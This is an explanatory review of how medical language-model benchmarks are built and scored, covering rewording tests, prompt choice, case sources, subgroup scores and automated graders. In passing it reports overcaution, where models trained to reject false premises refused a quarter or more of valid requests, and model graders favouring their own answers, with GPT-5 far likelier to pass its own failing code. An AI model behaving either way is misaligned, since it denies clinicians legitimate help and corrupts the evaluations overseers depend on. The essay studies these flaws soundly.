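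The flip rate is misleading on its own because a model can be consistently wrong. Model B has a flip rate of 0%, but so would a model that answered every question with "ask your doctor". A published flip rate also needs a definition, because some researchers count the share of cases with at least one flip, which would be 100% for Model A instead of 20%.

Worst-case accuracy depends on how many wordings the researchers try. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a model would get 59% of cases right in every wording when tested with five wordings, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of wordings.

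### Would the answer have changed anyway?

Many models vary their answers even when the question stays the same. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *This Treatment Works, Right?* before attributing differences in answers to the wording. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the same treatment in positive and negative terms, such as whether it works and whether it doesn't. Another model judged which conclusion each answer supported.

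The positive and negative questions led to different conclusions 28.0% of the time. But when the team asked the positive question twice with the same wording, the answers still differed 23.8% of the time, so the framing accounts for the remaining 4.2 points. Without the repeated question, a reader might have attributed all 28.0 points to framing. Framing had a larger effect in conversations where the user kept pushing the same view.

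An early study of cancer advice lacked this baseline. *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information* (Chen, Kann and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5's treatment advice for 26 descriptions of breast, prostate and lung cancer, with each question phrased in four ways. Oncologists scored the answers on five criteria. All four phrasings earned identical scores for only 9 of the 26 descriptions.

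The phrasing may have affected the answers a good deal. When the question asked for a treatment "according to NCCN", one of 26 answers included a treatment that no guideline recommends for that cancer, compared with six of 26 when the question began "What is the treatment for". But the team asked the model each question only once, so random variation could explain some of the differences. The grading was also uncertain, as all three oncologists agreed on only 62% of the scores. The two questions also differ in more than wording, because the first specifies which source the model should follow.

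### Tone, typing errors and irrelevant details

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, did subtract the changes in answers that came from asking the same question again. They took patients' messages from Reddit and from a set of invented cancer patients and altered them in nine ways, including typing errors, extra spaces, capital letters, a different gender and more dramatic language. Four models, including GPT-4, answered each version, and the team recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage the problem at home.

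All nine changes made that advice less stable. Capital letters raised the rate of changed advice by 5.4 percentage points, and dramatic language raised it by 12.9. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but models more often told patients who needed care to manage at home, by 4.1 points on average and 5.9 with dramatic language. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would have missed this shift, because new errors in one direction can cancel out corrections in the other.

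A small model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote the messages for tone and gender and also classified the answers, so it probably changed some meanings and misread some answers. The team checked samples by hand. The typing errors and capital letters came from fixed rules instead of the model, and they also altered the advice, so faulty rewriting can't explain the whole result. All four models are now old.

A user's confident mistakes can also affect an answer. According to *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when the prompt asserted a wrong opinion. The study advises phrasing such opinions tentatively, but a patient who is sure of a wrong diagnosis is unlikely to do so.

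Doctors may also react to tone and presentation. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) therefore compares models with clinicians on cases that differ in gender, style or format. The clinicians' answers help show whether a change is irrelevant. If most clinicians change their advice when a case is reworded, the rewording probably altered or hid a clinical fact.

Wu and colleagues built clinical judgement into NOHARM from the start. For each of its 100 cases, specialists received a list of 20 changes that a language model had written, such as an extra item of medical history. They chose ten that would make the case look different without affecting their recommendations, for a total of 1,000 variants. (These contain much less information than 1,000 separate patients would, since variants of one case share its difficulties.)

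Every model did worse on the variants, though clinical retrieval tools declined less than general models. Wu and colleagues show the decline by plotting worst-case F1 against the number of variants. Part of that decline is built into the measure, because the worst of several answers can't be better than the first. A model whose answers vary randomly would show a similar curve even if the changes to the case had no effect on it. Repeating the original case as many times as there are variants would separate this random variation from the effect of the changes.

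The comparison between retrieval tools and general models is more convincing because both were tested on the same variants. The retrieval tools may, however, give more consistent answers to any question, reworded or not. Hospitals would benefit from that consistency either way, but only repeating each question unchanged, as a baseline, would show whether the tools are better at ignoring irrelevant details.

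### When the answer should change

Changing the kidney result in a question tests whether a model uses the facts it receives. The fairest way to score this is to pair the two versions and give credit only if the model answers 425 mg for the first result and 275 mg for the second. A model that gets 90% of the original questions and 90% of the altered ones right could get as few as 80% of the pairs right, because its errors might fall on different pairs.

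The altered question should normally start a new conversation. *Same Facts, Different Updates*, a study of how models allocate medical resources, adds one sentence about a patient, with or without the model's earlier answer in view. Its title suggests that this choice affects how models respond. A benchmark for a chatbot should test both set-ups, since doctors often add a test result halfway through a conversation, and the model might stick to the dose it has already recommended.

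Another useful change is to replace a real drug name with an invented one. If a question asks about "dimicillin" instead of ampicillin, the model should warn that no such drug exists rather than explain it. Mo and colleagues examined 70 answers in which models treated invented drugs as real, and found that 79% contained information that belonged to real drugs. A pharmacist might find such an answer convincing because much of it would be true of another medicine.

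A question can also be reworded to include a false premise. "Why is acetaminophen safer than ibuprofen for this patient?" may be a sensible question, but replacing "ibuprofen" with "Tylenol" makes its premise false, because Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen. In *When helpfulness backfires*, GPT-4o at first accepted every such premise. After the researchers told it that it could refuse and should first recall facts about the drugs, it rejected 47 of 50 and gave the right reason.

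The researchers also trained two smaller models to reject false premises, then gave each 20 valid requests. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. The paper presents this as a good balance between safety and usefulness, but refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious problem in a clinic. With only 20 requests, the true rates are very uncertain. A test of false premises therefore needs a matching set of true ones, large enough to show whether a model has started to reject too many valid requests.

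### Do better instructions help?

On NOHARM, asking for a complete plan raised general models' scores but lowered those of the clinical retrieval tools. Wu and colleagues think the tools already had carefully written instructions from their developers, which the extra prompt may have interfered with. As a group, the tools scored higher than the best general models in every condition, but if the scores had been closer, the choice of prompt could have changed which ranked first.

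More elaborate instructions don't always help general models either. Before comparing newer models on adverse event reports, Jung and colleagues tried six prompting strategies on ChatGPT 5.0 (Instant) in November 2025. They ran each strategy five times on the same set of reports:

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Named a drug the experts suspected | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
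| Naïve | Name the drug most likely to be responsible | 92.0% | 9.2 s |
| Tree of thought | Compare several suspects first | 90.2% | 10.6 s |
| ReAct | Separate the reasoning from the decision | 89.8% | 13.8 s |
| Role | Act as a drug-safety expert | 88.0% | 4.2 s |
| Self-consistency | Draft several conclusions and pick the most consistent | 87.6% | 37.6 s |
| Chain of thought | Work through set steps | 87.1% | 22.2 s |

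The plainest prompt scored highest, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and the top and bottom strategies differed by only about two of the 45 scored reports. A real difference of a few points in either direction is therefore still possible. Answers also varied between runs of the same prompt, with agreement across the five runs between 0.71 and 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

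Worked examples made more difference in an older study. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on 219 pharmacy exam questions in *Evaluating accuracy and reproducibility of large language model performance*. Asking it to think step by step hardly changed its score, while examples with the reasoning written out raised it from 71.5% to as much as 77.4%. The answers didn't become more consistent. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show that newer models no longer need examples.

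### Whose prompt should a test use?

Giving every model the same standard prompt supports the claim that one model did better than another under those instructions. The results are easy to reproduce, but the prompt can favour some products, as the NOHARM results show. The ranking would be more trustworthy if evaluators ran two or three standard prompts and checked whether the order changed.

Results from the vendor's best prompt support a claim about a product, provided the vendor builds the prompt in and users can't remove it. A hospital could reasonably rely on GPT-4o's 47 rejections out of 50 if its software always added the instructions that produced them, but a patient using an ordinary chatbot could not.

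Vendors should choose their best prompt on one set of cases and test it on another. Otherwise they may pick a prompt that scored well only by chance. Jung and colleagues chose tree of thought for their later comparison partly because it agreed best with the experts on 17 reports that had a single suspect. With so few reports, another strategy could easily have come out ahead.

Only prompts like those users write can support a claim about ordinary use. They should come from real messages where possible, with the spelling mistakes, brand names and missing details left in. They should also reflect how little people may type. In a trial that Wu and colleagues ran alongside NOHARM, doctors who used GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case. Even then, a good score shows only that the model's answers suit those messages, and people can still make mistakes when they act on the advice,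 as the Bean trial showed.

Testers should also use the product the way its users will. When Wu and colleagues entered cases by hand into several clinical products, the scores were lower than in automated tests of the same systems. Updates may explain some of the gap, because the two rounds took place at different times. Even so, a hospital whose doctors will type into a web page has good reason to test the product through that page.

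The right mix of prompts depends on the claim. The hypothetical prescription checker reads medication lists from hospital records, so its test should use the fixed instructions it will run with and vary the lists' brand names, abbreviations and layout. A test of a chatbot for cancer patients needs many more wordings from patients. For both products, a severe error in one realistic wording should count against the product even if nine others produce safe advice, because a patient or pharmacist will usually ask only once.

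## Where should cases come from, and whose care should they represent?

Rewording a case shows whether a model's advice holds for one patient, but a claim of safety also depends on which patients are in the test. In a 2025 *JAMA* review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, Bedi and colleagues found that only 5% used data from real patient care. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* reports a breakdown in which 15.8% of the studies considered fairness and prescriptions made up 0.2% of the applications tested, or about one study.

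Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) later reviewed 4,609 studies with the help of language models. They found that 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. The rise from 5% to 23% may not all be progress, because the reviews cover overlapping years and may have defined real patient data differently. Many studies also describe their data poorly. Of the 187 studies reviewed in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, 24% used real patient data, and another 26% didn't give enough detail to tell.

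### Six sources of cases

Suppose a 79-year-old woman with bowel cancer is about to start capecitabine. Her kidneys work at well below half the normal rate, so she needs a lower dose. She also takes a herbal tablet she hasn't mentioned to her oncologist. An exam question about her would state her kidney result and leave out the tablet. A journal would probably publish her case only if something surprising happened. Her daughter might ask a helpline whether the tablet is all right with chemotherapy, without mentioning her mother's kidneys. Her hospital record would contain several kidney results from different months, and possibly two medication lists that disagree.

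| Source | What it keeps | What it distorts | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam banks | Settled knowledge, with an agreed answer | The author has already picked out the relevant facts | None |
| Vignettes written by a language model | Any mix of age, illness and drugs the designer wants | Patients tend to look like textbook examples | None, if no real record goes into the prompt |
| Published case reports | The course of an illness and its treatment | Unusual cases are over-represented | Low, though a rare cancer can identify someone |
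| Patients' questions | Ordinary words, worries and missing facts | Only people who ask for help appear, and nobody can check the facts | Moderate, because messages can contain personal details |
| Clinicians' chats | Medical shorthand and real points of doubt | Only doctors who use chatbots appear, with the questions they think worth asking | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Health records | Old results, contradictions and abbreviations | Staff don't write everything down, and each hospital has its own habits | High |

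The best source of cases depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. Health records are the natural test for a prescription checker because it will read them, which is why the NHS medication study used them. They are a poor test for a patient chatbot because patients' messages don't read like hospital records. PanCanBench's helpline questions are closer to what such a chatbot would receive, although people who never contact a helpline may ask different questions.

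Records and case reports also show what a doctor did, which isn't always what the doctor should have done. ODBB's case-report items had this problem, and a benchmark built from hospital records would have it too if it used past prescriptions as the answer key. Real cases can also become less realistic during editing, as may have happened when NOHARM's reviewers filled in missing facts that a model should perhaps have asked about.

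Vignettes are the quickest way to fill a gap in the cases, such as a lack of pregnant women with lymphoma. But a language model trained on little text about such patients may write unrealistic vignettes. If the model being tested was trained on similar text, the vignettes may fail to test for the gaps in its training, which would inflate its score. Having a specialist review the vignettes would catch some of these problems, but it would use up the time they were meant to save.

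### What privacy costs

Privacy rules limit which models researchers can test as well as who can see the cases. For the first MedHELM results, which Stanford HAI presented in February 2025, the team chose six models available inside Stanford Medicine's secure system, because patient data can't go to public online services. They completed 170 of 186 planned runs. The other 16 were missing because the secure system couldn't run the two smallest models on eight private datasets.

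The published version of *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* keeps 14 of its 37 benchmarks private and requires approval for access to another seven. Researchers elsewhere can submit a model, which the Stanford team runs on the private data, publishing only the scores. As with other private tests, an outside pharmacist can't look at a medication item and object to its reference answer.

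The private records came from Stanford Health Care, so a good score on them is evidence of how well a model handles one American health system's patients and note-writing habits. Other hospitals could run the same tasks on their own records, but MedHELM's cost of $805 to $1,850 per model, at May 2025 prices, doesn't include preparing those records.

### MedHELM's list of tasks

MedHELM's designers started from what people in healthcare do all day. They drew up 98 tasks and asked 29 clinicians from 14 specialties to review them. The clinicians rated the list's coverage at 4.21 out of 5 and made 107 comments, and the designers expanded it to 121 tasks in five categories. They then matched benchmarks to the categories and tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025:

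| Category | Benchmarks | Lowest to highest model score |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Medical research assistance | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Clinical decision support | 12 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Administration and workflow | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

The team suggests that models do well at notes and patient communication because these tasks suit their strength in language. Differences in grading may also explain part of the gap. Language models graded the notes for accuracy, completeness and clarity, while many decision-support items have one right answer and no partial credit. A hospital shouldn't conclude from the table that a model is safer at writing discharge instructions than at planning treatment.

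Coverage is also thinner than 121 tasks might suggest, because 15 of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark each. The list is organised by type of work rather than type of patient, so a benchmark could include every task on it without including anyone with a rare cancer. A cancer centre can still use it as a checklist, marking the tasks its product will perform and ignoring the scores for the rest.

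### HealthBench and the comparison with doctors

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on the benchmark's 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, and on the 48,000 points in its rubrics. The conversations are simulated. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* says they were produced through synthetic generation and adversarial testing by people.

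OpenAI compared its models with doctors at answering medical questions. Doctors who wrote without a model's help scored lowest, but doctors could improve the answers of OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 were outscoring the doctors. OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers.

MedHELM adds that HealthBench tests a single reply, with no follow-up questions, and that its rubrics reward exhaustive, cautious answers. According to the paper, this is a good stress test for a chatbot that advises patients on its own, but a poor match for an assistant that works with a doctor. If the woman on capecitabine reported severe diarrhoea, an oncologist might write "Stop the tablets and come in today." That advice would be safe, but a rubric could deduct points for what it leaves out.

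HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026, with conversations written by doctors about consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

| Who answered | Score | Points above or below the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
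| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Doctors, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

About a third of the examples came from red teaming, in which doctors looked for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their normal share. The doctors' score of 43.7 therefore doesn't mean that doctors give good advice 44% of the time, and the score for ChatGPT for Clinicians can't be read that way either. Before the product's launch, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, which leaves about 28 that they didn't.

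The score of 59.0 and the 99.6% figure come from different cases marked in different ways, and neither is an error rate for cancer patients. The 99.6% could be too high, because a doctor reading a plausible answer may not notice what it leaves out. The 59.0 includes points for thoroughness on unusually hard cases.

### Choosing cases because models failed them

OpenAI's own results show how strongly the selection affects a score. HealthBench has a Hard version, with 1,000 conversations on which most models still failed, and a Consensus version, which keeps only the most thoroughly validated criteria. OpenAI published these scores, in percent, with the release of GPT-5 in 2025:

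| Model | Consensus | Full HealthBench | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 95.7 | 67.2 | 46.2 |
| o3 | 92.8 | 59.8 | 31.6 |
| o1 | 91.5 | 41.8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 32.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o looks nearly ready for use in the first column and useless in the last. The Hard version separates the models well and keeps them in the same order as the full test, so it's a good tool for tracking progress, but a hospital can't use it to learn how often GPT-4o's answers would have been poor.

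Selection can also distort comparisons if a developer picks cases that its own model got wrong. Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 cases. Each fails 100, and 50 of those failures are shared. One developer builds a test from the 100 cases its model failed. Its model scores 0% and the rival scores 50%, although they did equally well on the full set. The developer then releases a new version that gets those 100 cases right but fails 100 others. The new version scores 100% on the test even though it is no safer for patients.

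OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both effects in tests that aren't specific to health. One set of safety tests uses cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly, and the company warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Another uses prompts designed to get past the safeguards of earlier models. Two of those models did worse than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says is expected. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it hadn't used to produce training data, to check that the new model's resistance wasn't limited to familiar attacks. A health benchmark could similarly reserve some doctors' red-team cases for testing only.

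To the extent that OpenAI used its own models to find HealthBench Professional's hard cases, the selection should have helped rival models and doctors, whose weaknesses weren't targeted. In that respect, the models' lead over the doctors is more impressive. But a developer also knows its own models' failures best and can train the next model to avoid them. We can't tell from the published scores which effect was larger.

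Including extra hard cases does little harm if the developer publishes how it chose them. Suppose 10% of a pool of conversations are hard, and a model scores 70 on the ordinary ones and 30 on the hard ones, for an average of 66. A benchmark with 3.5 times the usual share of hard cases (35%) would give the same model 56, but anyone who knew the sampling rates could calculate the pool average from the benchmark results. The red-team cases are harder to correct for, because nobody knows how often ordinary users ask questions like those of a doctor who is trying to make the model fail.

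Readers also need to check the date of any score they quote. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's system card on 3 September 2026 and revised its HealthBench scores on 22 September, after finding a misconfiguration in the original evaluations. It also advises against comparing scores between system cards, since the graders and datasets change.

### Whose care does the test cover?

People often describe a benchmark as diverse because it includes many countries or specialties. For a safety claim, the more useful question is whether it covers the patients and settings that the claim names. The characteristics that need attention are those that can change the right answer:

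| Characteristic | How it can change the answer |
|---|---|
| Cancer type | A rare sarcoma may have no well-tested first choice of drug |
| Age | Children's doses usually depend on body size, and a frail adult may not tolerate a standard dose |
| Pregnancy | Methotrexate can end a pregnancy or harm the fetus |
| Kidney and liver function | Carboplatin doses depend on the kidneys, and doxorubicin doses on the liver |
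| Inherited drug metabolism | Some people need far less mercaptopurine, a leukaemia drug |
| Language | A patient may describe a symptom in a way that doesn't translate directly |
| National drug names and formularies | One brand name can mean different drugs in two countries, and the recommended drug may not be available |

(A formulary is the list of medicines that a hospital or health system supplies.)

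The ancestry of a benchmark's patients can affect which genetic risks it tests. For mercaptopurine, variants of the gene *TPMT* explain much of the inherited risk of toxicity in people of European descent, while *NUDT15* variants are more important in people of East Asian descent. A benchmark written around European patients might test only *TPMT* and give full marks to a model that can't account for *NUDT15*. But items shouldn't reward guessing a dose from a patient's ethnicity, and should either supply the genetic results or give credit for asking for them.

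Broad coverage can leave very few cases in each group. HealthBench's 49 languages and 26 specialties form 1,274 combinations, so its 5,000 conversations average fewer than four per combination. That is too few to support a claim about, say, oncology advice in Portuguese. Smaller evaluations often use only one language. In the ophthalmology review, only 24 of the 187 studies were multilingual.

No benchmark can include every combination of these characteristics, and hospitals don't need one that does. A product for adults on cancer tablets should be tested thoroughly on poor kidney function and very little on childhood leukaemia. Evaluators can also group cases in which the answer changes for the same reason, such as those about carboplatin, capecitabine and methotrexate, because poor kidney function affects the doses of all three.

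### Two tests from China

Wu and colleagues wrote their medication benchmark in Chinese rather than translating an American one, which would have tested the language but kept American drug names and treatment habits. Its separate dataset for people who shouldn't take a drug is a good idea, but a single score for all of them can't show whether a model does worse with pregnant patients than with patients who have kidney disease.

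A translated benchmark would miss the errors that models make about traditional Chinese medicines. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, asked eight models to list the ingredients of 220 of these medicines, picked at random from China's official pharmacopoeia. Every model got most of the lists wrong. The models often took a medicine's name literally, or listed the one herb in the name and filled in the rest with common herbs.

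One model, BianCang-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, included liquorice in 153 of its 220 answers, although only 55 of the medicines contain it, so at least 98 answers were wrong about liquorice. This could affect safety, because large amounts of liquorice can lower potassium and disturb the heart's rhythm. A model that includes liquorice this often will raise false alarms about it, and this one also left out many rarer herbs entirely.

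Li and colleagues then gave the models ingredient lists to verify. Half the lists were correct, and in the other half the team had replaced 50% of the ingredients. Accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. When the team gave Llama3-Chinese-8B-Instruct the ten most relevant entries from the pharmacopoeia with each question, accuracy rose to 82%. The model still got nearly one in five wrong, even though the entries came from the same book as the answer key. A hospital would also have to deal with products that aren't in the book.

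The tested models were small or old, and current ones may recognize many more of these medicines. The method is still useful, and other countries could apply it to their own drug names. The capecitabine patient's herbal tablet is a realistic case to test this way, because her oncologist can't check for interactions until someone has identified what the tablet contains.

### When a good average hides a bad subgroup

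Suppose a model gets 95% of 950 common cases right and 60% of 50 rare ones. Its overall accuracy is

(950 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.60) / 1,000 = 0.9325

or about 93.3%. Patients with rare conditions are eight times as likely to get a wrong answer (40% against 5%), but the average has barely moved. The model could get every rare case wrong and still score 90.25%, enough to pass a 90% threshold.

One remedy is to set a minimum score for each important subgroup as well as for the whole test. A hospital that knows a prescription checker falls below the minimum for patients with poor kidney function can send those patients' prescriptions to a pharmacist and use the checker for everyone else. If it knew only the 93.3% score, it would have no reason to handle any patient's prescriptions differently.

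The usual objection is that small subgroups give uncertain estimates. With 30 right answers out of 50, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. Setting minimums for many subgroups also makes a good model more likely to fail one by chance. For example, a model might have a true accuracy of 95% in each of 20 subgroups and need to score at least 90% on 50 cases from each. It would have about a 4% chance of failing any particular subgroup, but a 54% chance of failing at least one.

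This is a good argument against setting dozens of minimums, but not against setting a few. Evaluators can choose the subgroups before testing, based on how dangerous a mistake would be, and collect extra cases for them. A test with 500 common and 500 rare cases would measure the rare group far more precisely. The raw average would fall to 77.5%, but weighting the two groups by their real shares would bring it back to 93.3%.

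Some groups will remain too small, because a rare cancer may have only a few dozen suitable cases in a whole country. Passing the model by default would be wrong, since nobody has shown that it's safe for those patients. Leaving them out of the claim is more honest, but it could leave them worse off if their local hospital has no specialist and the model's advice, even with a score of 60%, would be better than what they get now. For these groups, evaluators could compare the model with current care on the few cases available and publish every answer, so that specialists can judge the mistakes.

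## How reliable are the grades, and how many cases are enough?

A minimum score for each patient group protects those patients only if the grades are accurate and the test has enough cases to reveal rare mistakes. To grade free-text advice, researchers mainly rely on clinicians who read it, a fixed program that compares it with the reference answer, or a language model that scores it against a rubric.

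Clinicians understand what an answer implies, but they often disagree and their time is expensive. Zhang and colleagues estimated that an oncologist would need about 67 hours to check one verdict for each of ODBB's 2,005 items, so checking all nine models would take about 600 hours. A program costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same answer the same verdict, but it recognises only the wordings its programmers anticipated. Language models used as graders handle varied wording better, but they can make the same kinds of mistakes as the models they grade.

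### Measuring agreement with kappa

Researchers usually check a grader against clinicians on a sample of answers. Raw agreement can mislead, because two graders will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose a physician and an automated grader both check whether a set of treatment plans includes 200 recommended actions. The numbers are invented:

| | Physician: included | Physician: missing | Total |
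|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: included | 130 | 10 | 140 |
| Grader: missing | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of 200 actions, or 90%. Each marks 70% of the actions as included, so two graders who chose at random in those proportions would agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

(0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.76

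Kappa measures how much two graders agree after correcting for chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters most when errors are rare. If a physician finds severe errors in 10 of 200 answers and a grader calls every answer safe, they agree on 95% of the answers, but kappa is 0. Weighted kappa is for ordered verdicts, such as "missing", "partly covered" and "fully covered", and it counts a one-step disagreement less than a two-step one.

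### NOHARM's automated grader

In NOHARM, Gemini 3 Flash picks out each action in a model's plan and matches it to the experts' list. Gemini 3.5 Flash then reviews the matches. Wu and colleagues compared the results with 1,410 labels from three physicians. Weighted kappa averaged 0.804 between the grader and the physicians, and 0.784 between pairs of physicians.

The grader therefore agreed with the physicians at least as well as they agreed among themselves. That doesn't mean it is more accurate than a physician, since a grader that takes the middle view whenever physicians disagree will agree fairly well with all of them. The overall kappa also gives a missing steroid no more weight than missing advice about diet, so a hospital would learn more from a separate figure for severe errors.

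Google's models do the grading, so the grades might be biased towards Google's answers. Wu and colleagues tried other models in the review stage and got kappas of 0.816 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.801 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's models still performed best under the Claude and Gemini graders, so bias towards a grader's own company can't explain OpenAI's lead.

A grader's agreement with experts is weaker evidence of reliability when the experts disagree with each other. On 424 of PanCanBench's criteria, GPT-5, the grader, had an average kappa of 0.528 with two oncologists in training, who had a kappa of only 0.518 with each other. Zhao and colleagues reasonably call the grader comparable to the experts, but a patient group shouldn't rely on small score differences, which the experts might not reproduce.

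Scores can depend more on who writes the rubric than on who applies it. When GPT-5 also wrote PanCanBench's rubrics, scores rose by an average of 17.9 points, but 18 of the 22 models moved by no more than one place in the ranking. Model-written rubrics may therefore be good enough to rank models, but a pass mark of 80% would generally be easier to reach with them.

### ODBB's scoring program

ODBB's scoring program contains no language model. When the correct response is to request a missing fact, the program uses a dictionary of synonyms to match the model's request to the expected one. When the correct response is to proceed, the program compares the model's next step with the guideline's wording, using a word-overlap threshold of 0.35. It also checks for opposite meanings, because "start panitumumab" and "do not start panitumumab" share most of their words.

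The program has 14 failure labels. Twelve describe clinical errors, such as acting when the model should have stopped or recommending a contraindicated drug, and two cover answers in an unusable format. Anyone who disputes a verdict can trace it to the rule that produced it. But word overlap is a crude measure of meaning. For a woman whose breast cancer has spread to her brain, "see the section on cerebral deposits" and "go to CNS metastasis management" give the same direction but share no words.

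Two oncologists reviewed the program's verdicts on a sample of 225 answers. They agreed with 93.1% of the verdicts they could judge, with weighted kappas of 0.939 for one oncologist and 0.790 for the other. But they saw the reference answer and the program's verdict before giving their own, which probably raised the agreement, as in the NHS medication study. Their kappa with each other was 0.757, but they had only 25 items in common and had both seen the same verdicts on those. The paper credits two of its authors with clinical adjudication. If they were the reviewers, they had a stake in the result.

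The disagreements could affect ODBB's main finding, that 42.1% of the items were not solved by any model. Zhang and colleagues defend the finding by noting that the oncologists endorsed all nine "incorrect" verdicts in the sample. But on 481 of the 845 unsolved items, all nine models' answers were graded "partial", and one oncologist disagreed with 9% of the partial verdicts. If 9% of partial verdicts should have been "correct", and these errors were randomly distributed, 57% of those 481 items (1 − 0.91⁹) would have at least one correct answer, which is enough for an item to count as solved.

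The real share is probably much lower, because partial answers to the unsolved items averaged only 0.09 out of 1 for content. Oncologists could check this by grading a sample of those answers without seeing how the program graded them.

### Errors that graders miss

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested graders by planting errors in correct runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents look up patient records and propose orders. Each of the 416 faulty copies contained one error, such as a tenfold overdose or the wrong patient. MedAgentBench's own grader passed all 38 copies in which the agent skipped a laboratory check that it should have made before placing an order.

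Six language models also served as graders. With only the agent's final answer, they couldn't detect errors that left it unchanged, yet they flagged 56% of the correct runs. With every action and the data the agent had received, they flagged only 6% to 8% of the correct runs and were much better at telling faulty runs from correct ones. Medical training didn't help MedGemma, which did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only grader to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

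Together, the graders and a stricter rule-based checker caught 97% of the planted errors. That is promising, but the checker had an advantage because its rules cover many of the kinds of error that Ghafouri planted. The correct runs also had to pass the checker to enter the study, so they can't be used to estimate how often it raises false alarms.

Automated graders have particular trouble with omissions, which make up most of NOHARM's severe errors. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models, including GPT-5 Mini, could detect when answers to medical questions left out something important. The probability that a model rated a randomly chosen complete answer above an incomplete one ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. Clinicians using these ratings to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would have had to read at least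 90% of all the answers.

Even when a model grader and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case about pregnancy, the clinician noted a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model flagged a missing warning about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. GPT-4.1 produced some of the study's reference labels by applying clinicians' criteria, so those labels aren't purely human judgements.

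NOHARM's grader has an easier task because it receives the experts' list and only has to check whether each action is in the plan. That is a good reason to give graders a specific list instead of asking them whether anything is missing. *AI Consilium* (2026) also recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion, and cites a study in which the best of five automated graders matched human ratings on only some of 11 criteria.

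### Do graders favour their own answers?

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family answer 620 real questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. To separate favouritism from quality, the team compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. A model that ranks its own answer second when the others rank it 3.5 on average has favoured itself by 1.5 places.

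All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32. Models from the same company ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than other companies' models did, though this average includes each model's ranking of its own answers. Removing the rubric left the bias about the same, and showing the authors' names reduced it by only 0.09 places. The models may therefore be responding to a familiar style or to shared standards for a good answer.

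Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't yet show which rankings were more accurate. A model that treats a warning as important will include it in its own answers and give higher grades to other answers that include it, and sometimes the warning will in fact be important.

Objective tests make that explanation less convincing as a general defence. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used coding problems whose answers a computer can check. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass code that had failed the check when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. Measured against the majority view of five other models, the bias shifted some models' HealthBench scores by about 10 points and GPT-5's by about 4. Criteria about emergency referrals were among the most affected. However,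 the Llama models showed no strong bias towards themselves on HealthBench.

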